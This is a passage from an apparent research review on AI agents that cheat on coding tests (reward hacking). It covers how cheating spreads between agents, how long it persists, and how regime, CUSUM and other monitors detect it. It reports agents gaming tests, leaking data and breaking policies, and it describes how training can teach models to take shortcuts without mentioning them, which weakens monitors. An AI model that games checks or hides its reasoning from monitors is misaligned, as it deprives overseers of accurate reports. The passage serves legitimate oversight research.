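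Models differed greatly. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat.

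### How long the effect lasts

Vaid then gave agents a new problem with an empty record, while the earlier conversation was still in their context. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on details of the conversation that were missing from the notes.

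About 95% of agents in similar conditions cheated on the first problem. If the same was true here, an agent that cheated on the first problem had a little over a 70% chance of cheating on the second. That resembles the probability of staying in a moderately persistent regime, though measured per problem instead of per step. But two problems are too few to estimate a dwell time, and because the agent could still see its first cheat, it could have cheated again without any hidden cause.

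The effect was even shorter-lived in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. Researchers planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, though some of that gap may exist because certain problems were more tempting than others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

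### Transition probabilities that depend on context

A basic HMM has one chance of starting to misbehave at every step. Vaid's results show that this can be badly wrong. Treat each problem as one step, and let *c* be 1 if an accepted cheat is in view and 0 if only honest work is. The logistic curve that matches the two main figures is

P(start cheating) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.2 − 5.9*c*))

which gives 4% without the cheat and 94% with it. If half the steps in a data set had an accepted cheat in view, a fixed transition matrix would put the chance at 49%, which is far off in both cases. Researchers who left *c* out might also find a spurious extra regime, as in the simulations by Pohle and colleagues.

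The formula should also include other conditions. In three kinds of puzzle, Roth and colleagues found that agents generally cheated more as the task became harder. They cheated less when the prompt forbade it, but threats about losing had little effect on most models. Warnings and their timing also matter. In one of Vaid's experiments, after a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when a label said the system had accepted it.

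Gradual changes can also affect the chance of a sudden switch. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that an internal signal that the task is going badly rises before most instances of cheating, but 73% of runs without cheating also reach the level at which other agents cheat. This fits the recurrent model, in which drift makes a switch more likely, better than it fits a fixed threshold.

If the transitions depend on context, it is harder to say what the hidden regime explains that the context does not. The agents in these experiments had fixed weights, so anything that carried over from earlier steps had to be in their context or the files they could read. A hidden regime could still exist as a state that the model computes from that material and that an observer cannot easily infer. To find one, researchers would need to control for everything visible that affects cheating and check whether the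 agent's earlier choices still help predict its next one.

### Steps and slow movement over weeks

A deployed agent can also change from one week to the next. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Most of the scores concerned technical quality, such as delays and poorly synchronised sound and picture, so the study measured reliability, not misbehaviour.

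The researchers first had to separate changes in the agent's behaviour from differences between its reviewers. One reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague. The average score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the five months after correcting for such differences, but barely changed without the correction. A sudden change in measured behaviour may therefore come from a new reviewer, and the same could happen when a company replaces the language model that monitors its agents.

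Zhang and Esposito then fitted a random walk to the corrected scores and estimated how much the agent's reliability typically changed in a week. They repeated the estimate allowing jumps of any size on the three dates when the company released new versions, and again allowing an additional jump in late May, when the scores rose without any recorded release.

| Jumps allowed | Weekly movement in the overall score, in standard deviations | Weekly movement in the rate of critical failures, in percentage points |
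|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| At the three releases | 0.086 | 0.76 |
| At the releases and in late May | 0.000 | 0.67 |

They conclude that the overall score moved in a few steps and that critical failures changed more gradually. The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the estimate of zero remaining weekly movement suggests. The late-May jump was the largest shift in the data, and removing the largest shift would make even a true random walk look steadier. Removing it also leaves only eight intervals between batches, and the 95% interval for the remaining weekly movement extends to 0.151, twice the original estimate. The second conclusion is also uncertain, because the remaining movement in critical failures was no longer statistically significant.

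The cause of the late-May jump is unknown. The company may have changed something without recording it, the supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of interviews may have changed.

Whatever its cause, a step of this kind differs from a regime within a run. Each interview received one set of scores, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the agent changed during the interview. Reliability could rise in steps over months while agents drift within each interview, or the reverse. If researchers pool logs from several months and their model ignores the release date, they could mistake two versions of the agent for two regimes of one agent, because runs before and after a release may have different transition probabilities.

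## What regimes would and would not give a monitor

A monitor follows an agent during a run and warns people in time to act, which it can do with a single risk score. If agents misbehave in regimes, a monitor could also report what kind of misbehaviour is under way, when it began and how long it is likely to last. Researchers have published several monitors that give early warnings, most of them about task failure. Some use states that an observer can work out from the log and others use no states, but none of them infers a hidden regime.

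### A regime monitor step by step

A monitor based on a hidden Markov model (HMM) would work as follows.

1. Fit the model to past runs. A person reads steps from each regime and names it.
2. In a new run, update the probability of each regime after every step with the forward recursion.
3. Alert when the probability of a misbehaving regime passes a threshold.
4. With the alert, show the regime's name, its typical actions, the step at which the agent probably entered it and the time it is likely to last.

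After three warnings in a row, the monitor in the earlier example puts the probability of misbehaviour at 87%. Its alert could add that agents in this regime mostly edit test files, and that the regime lasts another four steps on average. With a hidden semi-Markov model, the estimate of remaining steps could depend on how long the agent has already been in the regime.

A probability also makes it easier to choose the threshold. If letting a misbehaving agent continue is nine times as bad as pausing an honest one, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of misbehaviour is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

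But a plain HMM gives no advance warning of a switch. The chance of one is the same at every normal step, so the step before a switch looks like any other normal step. A model can give advance warning only if its switching probability depends on something observable, or on a slowly changing quantity as in the recurrent model.

### Adding up small deviations

The standard way to detect a small but lasting change is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control. It keeps a running total:

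*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*)

Here *y*ₜ is the observation at step *t* and *k* is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor alerts when *S* reaches a limit. In this example, *y*ₜ is 1 for a warning and 0 otherwise, *k* is 0.2 and the limit is 2.6. A normal agent sets off warnings at 10% of steps, so *S* falls by 0.1 per step on average and stays near zero. If the warning rate is 30%, *S* climbs by an average of 0.1 per step.

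The table compares this with a regime monitor that uses the example's probabilities and alerts at 80%. Both start after a quiet stretch.

| Actual warning rate | Average steps to an alert, regime monitor | Average steps to an alert, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 530 | 500 |
| 20% | 77 | 53 |
| 30% | 28 | 21 |
| 60% (misbehaving) | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The two monitors raise false alarms about equally often. The regime monitor is faster by less than half a step when the agent switches to the 60% regime, but the CUSUM is faster by a quarter or more when the agent drifts to a rate of 20% or 30%. The regime monitor is slow at these lower rates because each warning multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 6, while each step without one divides them by 2.25. At any steady warning rate below about 31%, the evidence on balance favours the normal regime.

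So regimes do little to speed up detection, at least in this example. They help more with explaining the alert and choosing the threshold. The CUSUM's limit of 2.6 has no meaning until someone tests it on honest runs. Neither monitor is fast enough for the example agent, whose misbehaviour lasts only five steps on average.

### States that experts define

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose states are combinations of yes-or-no facts chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The monitor fits a Markov chain by counting transitions between these states in past runs, then computes the probability that the current run will stay safe, given its present state. If the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, that probability might be 0.86. If this is below the chosen threshold, say 0.9,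 the monitor adds a message to the agent's prompt giving the safety rule, the present state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

In simulated household tasks, these messages reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the messages. The alerts are easy to read because an expert wrote the states. But those states describe the kitchen rather than the agent, so the monitor cannot detect a change in the agent that has not yet affected its surroundings.

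*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies behaviour closer to misbehaviour, in which agents read sensitive data and then send something over the network. Fixed rules assign each step one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. A separate Markov chain for each category of task gives the probability of a violation within the next few steps. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

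Task category explains these results almost completely. Over all 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling runs, but in only 3 to 4% of debugging and system-administration runs. The test set holds a fifth of each category, so a rule that flagged every communication or data-handling run at its first step would catch 36 of the set's 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of its 34 safe runs. The monitor's figures are the same, but the rule would give more warning.

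The violation labels may also be wrong, because they depend on which tools the agent used. An agent that removed the private details before sending an email could still be labelled as leaking them.

### States learned from outcomes

The failure-warning system PrefixGuard needs no expert to define its states. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained it on runs from four agent benchmarks, using only each run's final success or failure as the label. It sorts every step into one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns during training. A small recurrent network then reads the events in order and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.

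Huang and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the monitor should flag about 10% of successful runs. The monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. It also ranked risky moments above safe ones better than four older log-analysis methods in all 24 settings tested.

The network's memory can take any value in a continuous range, so it is not a set of regimes. For human readers, the researchers also built an automaton from the same events, in which the current state and the next event determine the next state. It averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the setting, and kept 90.9% of the network's score for ranking risk. Like the state machines that Cho and colleagues fitted to logs, it has no hidden states, because anyone with the event types can work out the current state.

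The automaton can make a warning easier to check. In two runs that began the same way, an agent had to restore a customer's picture messaging. The failed run reached a state with an estimated risk of 0.965 at step 13 and returned to it at step 19, after repeating repairs that never changed the phone's network mode. The successful run stayed in a low-risk state. Because the states have no names, a person still had to read the log to find out what the failed agent had left undone.

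A state can also combine situations with different risks. In one state, the estimated risk of failure within three steps was 0.138. When the researchers added a rule that the agent should read something between any two changes, the same state split into cases with risks of 0.098, 0.158 and 0.308.

Predicting failure is also not the same as detecting misbehaviour. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs in an online shop against five of the shop's policies, including one that lets agents cancel only pending orders. Agents broke at least one policy in 21 of the 265 successful runs, and training a monitor only on failures gives it no basis for flagging these runs.

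### Scores without states

A monitor can also work without states. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression on 49 measurements from runs on two web-browsing benchmarks. Thirty-one come from the log, such as how often the agent has repeated an action. The other 18 come from asking the agent for its next action ten times at each step and measuring how much the answers differ.

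With the threshold set to stop no more than 10% of successful runs, this monitor stopped 32.0% of failed runs at or after the step where they went wrong. A method that needs access to the model's token probabilities stopped 29.6%.

When Pan and colleagues trained the monitor with every step of a failed run labelled as failing, it stopped 87 to 93% of successful runs at a threshold of 0.5. When they labelled only the steps from the key mistake onwards, it stopped about 28%. Some of this reduction must come from labelling fewer steps as failing, which lowers all the scores. But labelling every step is still a problem, because failed runs often begin in the same way as successful ones. A regime model would have the same problem if someone used the outcomes of whole runs to decide which regimes are bad.

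Any of these monitors might do well merely because failed runs differ in obvious ways. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recorded a model's activations in simulated customer-service runs and measured how far each step was from the average of successful runs:

*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √*d*

Here *h*ₜ holds the *d* activations at step *t*, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of those activations in successful runs. A run's score is the highest *z* among its steps. This score ranked a failed run above a successful one 78.7% of the time. The number of steps alone did so 71.6% of the time, and transcript length did so 64.0% of the time.

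The number of steps is an important baseline for regime monitors, because false alarms accumulate over a run. With one false alarm every 530 steps, the regime monitor in the example would flag about one in six normal runs of 100 steps, but only about one in 35 runs of 20 steps. If failed runs are longer than successful ones, the monitor would seem to predict failure even if its warnings were random.

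A monitor that names the step where a run went wrong needs a similar baseline. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time on sets of runs in which most agents gave up. The rule scores well because of how failures are labelled. Only 66 of 596 failures in one set had a step after which success was provably impossible, and the others are labelled by convention at the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers kept only failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance.

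| Monitor | What it follows | Type of state | What it predicts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues) | Facts chosen by experts | Observed | Unsafe situations | 65% less unsafe behaviour in household tasks |
| SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | Five risk levels set by rules | Observed | Mainly data leaks | 94.7% caught, 11.8% of safe runs flagged |
| PrefixGuard (Huang and colleagues) | Learned event types | Observed in the automaton; continuous memory in the network | Task failure | 56.1–93.0% caught with a 10% target for false alarms |
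| Web-agent monitor (Pan and colleagues) | 49 measurements of behaviour | None | Task failure | 32.0% caught with 10% of successful runs stopped |
| Activation distance (Naagarajan and Streif) | Distance from successful runs | None | Task failure | Ranks a failed run higher 78.7% of the time |

The results in the last column are not comparable with one another, because the tasks and the definitions of a catch differ.

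### How often an alert is right

The value of an alert depends heavily on how common cheating is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

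Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and flags 5% of honest ones. If *c* is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, the share of alerts that are right is

0.9*c* / (0.9*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*))

| Share of runs with cheating | Cheating runs flagged, per 1,000 runs | Honest runs flagged, per 1,000 runs | Alerts that are right | Unflagged runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7 | 50 | 13% | 0.1% |
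| 8.5% | 77 | 46 | 63% | 1% |
| 33.0% | 297 | 34 | 90% | 5% |
| 62.8% | 565 | 19 | 97% | 15% |

For the model that rarely cheats, seven of every eight alerts are false. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than 0.7% of honest runs. For the model that often cheats, nearly every alert is correct, but the agent also cheated in 15% of the unflagged runs, so the absence of an alert is no longer reassuring.

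The middle two rows show how quickly the rate can change. They come from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs, so the estimated rate also depends on how carefully researchers look for cheating.

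The reliability of an alert can vary even between agents working side by side. In Vaid's networks, an alert from this monitor would be right 93% of the time for agents with a cheating neighbour, but 27% for the others.

A regime monitor includes the base rate in its probability of switching. The example agent starts misbehaving at 5% of normal steps, so 92% of its 50-step runs would contain some misbehaviour. If cheating occurs in only 0.8% of 50-step runs, the probability of switching is about 0.016% per step. Three warnings in a row then raise the probability of misbehaviour to only 3%, compared with 87% for the example agent, and six are needed to pass 50%. With the highest rate in the tracker, the probability of switching is about 2% per step, and three warnings give 75%. A regime monitor fitted to a model that often cheats will therefore give greatly inflated probabilities when used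 on one that rarely does.

### When a fitted state is interpretable

An alert that names a regime is more persuasive than one that gives only a number, so the name needs justification. A fitted state is interpretable only if it recurs when researchers refit the model, transfers to new tasks and models, and predicts better than an unnamed score, and if intervening on it changes the agent's behaviour.

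To test whether a regime recurs, researchers can fit the model twice, on separate halves of the data, and use both versions to label the same new steps. Raw agreement between the two sets of labels can be high by chance. If one regime covers 80% of the steps in each version and a second covers the rest, two unrelated versions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of steps. The score needs to correct for chance agreement, as measures of agreement between annotators do. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's groups of hacking activations would probably do poorly on this test, because their boundaries changed with the labels used to train the encoder.

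SafetyDrift's "mild" risk level shows how a state can transfer between models but not between tasks. The probability of moving from "mild" to a violation in one step was 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 11.6% for Claude Haiku on the same scenarios, although the Haiku figure comes from only 19 runs. But an agent at this level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps in communication tasks, and a chance below 5% in technical tasks. When Dhodapkar and Pishori combined all the tasks, "mild" appeared more dangerous than "critical", at 46.3% against 29.5%, because it was more common in communication tasks.

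Unnamed scores do not always transfer either. Pan and colleagues' monitor did about as well on a new category of website as when it trained on that category. But Naagarajan and Streif's average of successful runs did not carry over to a different agent, so each new agent would need its own average. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how well PrefixGuard works on unseen tasks or agents.

So far, readable states predict slightly worse than the scores they replace. When Huang and colleagues gave their network the full description of each step instead of its event type, its ranking score rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Turning the network into an automaton lowered the score by about 9%. Some users may accept that loss to get alerts they can check. In that case the states are a convenient summary, and the fact that people can read them is not evidence that the agent has regimes.

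Looking for a single readable feature inside the model did not work well. Naagarajan and Streif broke activations into thousands of features and looked for ones that were active on failing steps but almost never on successful ones. Across four combinations of task and model, they found at most three. The best single feature ranked failed runs above successful ones 60 to 65% of the time, compared with 64 to 80% for the distance over all activations.

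Intervention is the most demanding test. Researchers would push the model's activations out of the suspected regime and check whether the misbehaviour stops and stays stopped. They would also try pushes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance might interrupt the agent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped reward hacking with such a push, but they based it on a continuous score, so the result is better evidence for the score than for any named state. ProbGuard's messages also changed behaviour, but a message that states the safety rule might have the same effect whatever state the agent is in.

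### When training changes what a model writes

Even a state that meets all these conditions can stop being useful for monitoring, because training can change the emissions while the behaviour behind them stays much the same. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, for example, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Suppose a monitor uses such mentions as its emission, honest steps never contain one, and the penalty raises the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned from 10% to 40%. Before the penalty, the absence of a mention reduced the odds of a shortcut by a factor of ten, but afterwards it should reduce them by a factor of only 2.5. If the model takes shortcuts at 10% of steps both before and after, the chance that a step without a mention contains a shortcut rises from 1.1% to 4.3%. A monitor with the old emission probabilities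 would still estimate 1.1%, and it would report about 30% fewer shortcuts although the model takes just as many.

Actions are harder to disguise than reasoning, but a monitor that relies on them alone catches less misbehaviour. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on command-line tasks as instructed. A language model then judged how suspicious each run looked. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the cheating runs when it could read everything, 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44% when it saw only the commands and their results. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, only about 7% of the alerts from the monitor that saw just commands and results would be correct.

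Researchers therefore need to re-estimate the emission probabilities whenever the model's training changes. This requires identifying cheating by some means other than the model's own account, such as hidden tests or comparing the files before and after the run. If these checks find more and more cheating in steps that the monitor classifies as normal, the emission probabilities have probably shifted.
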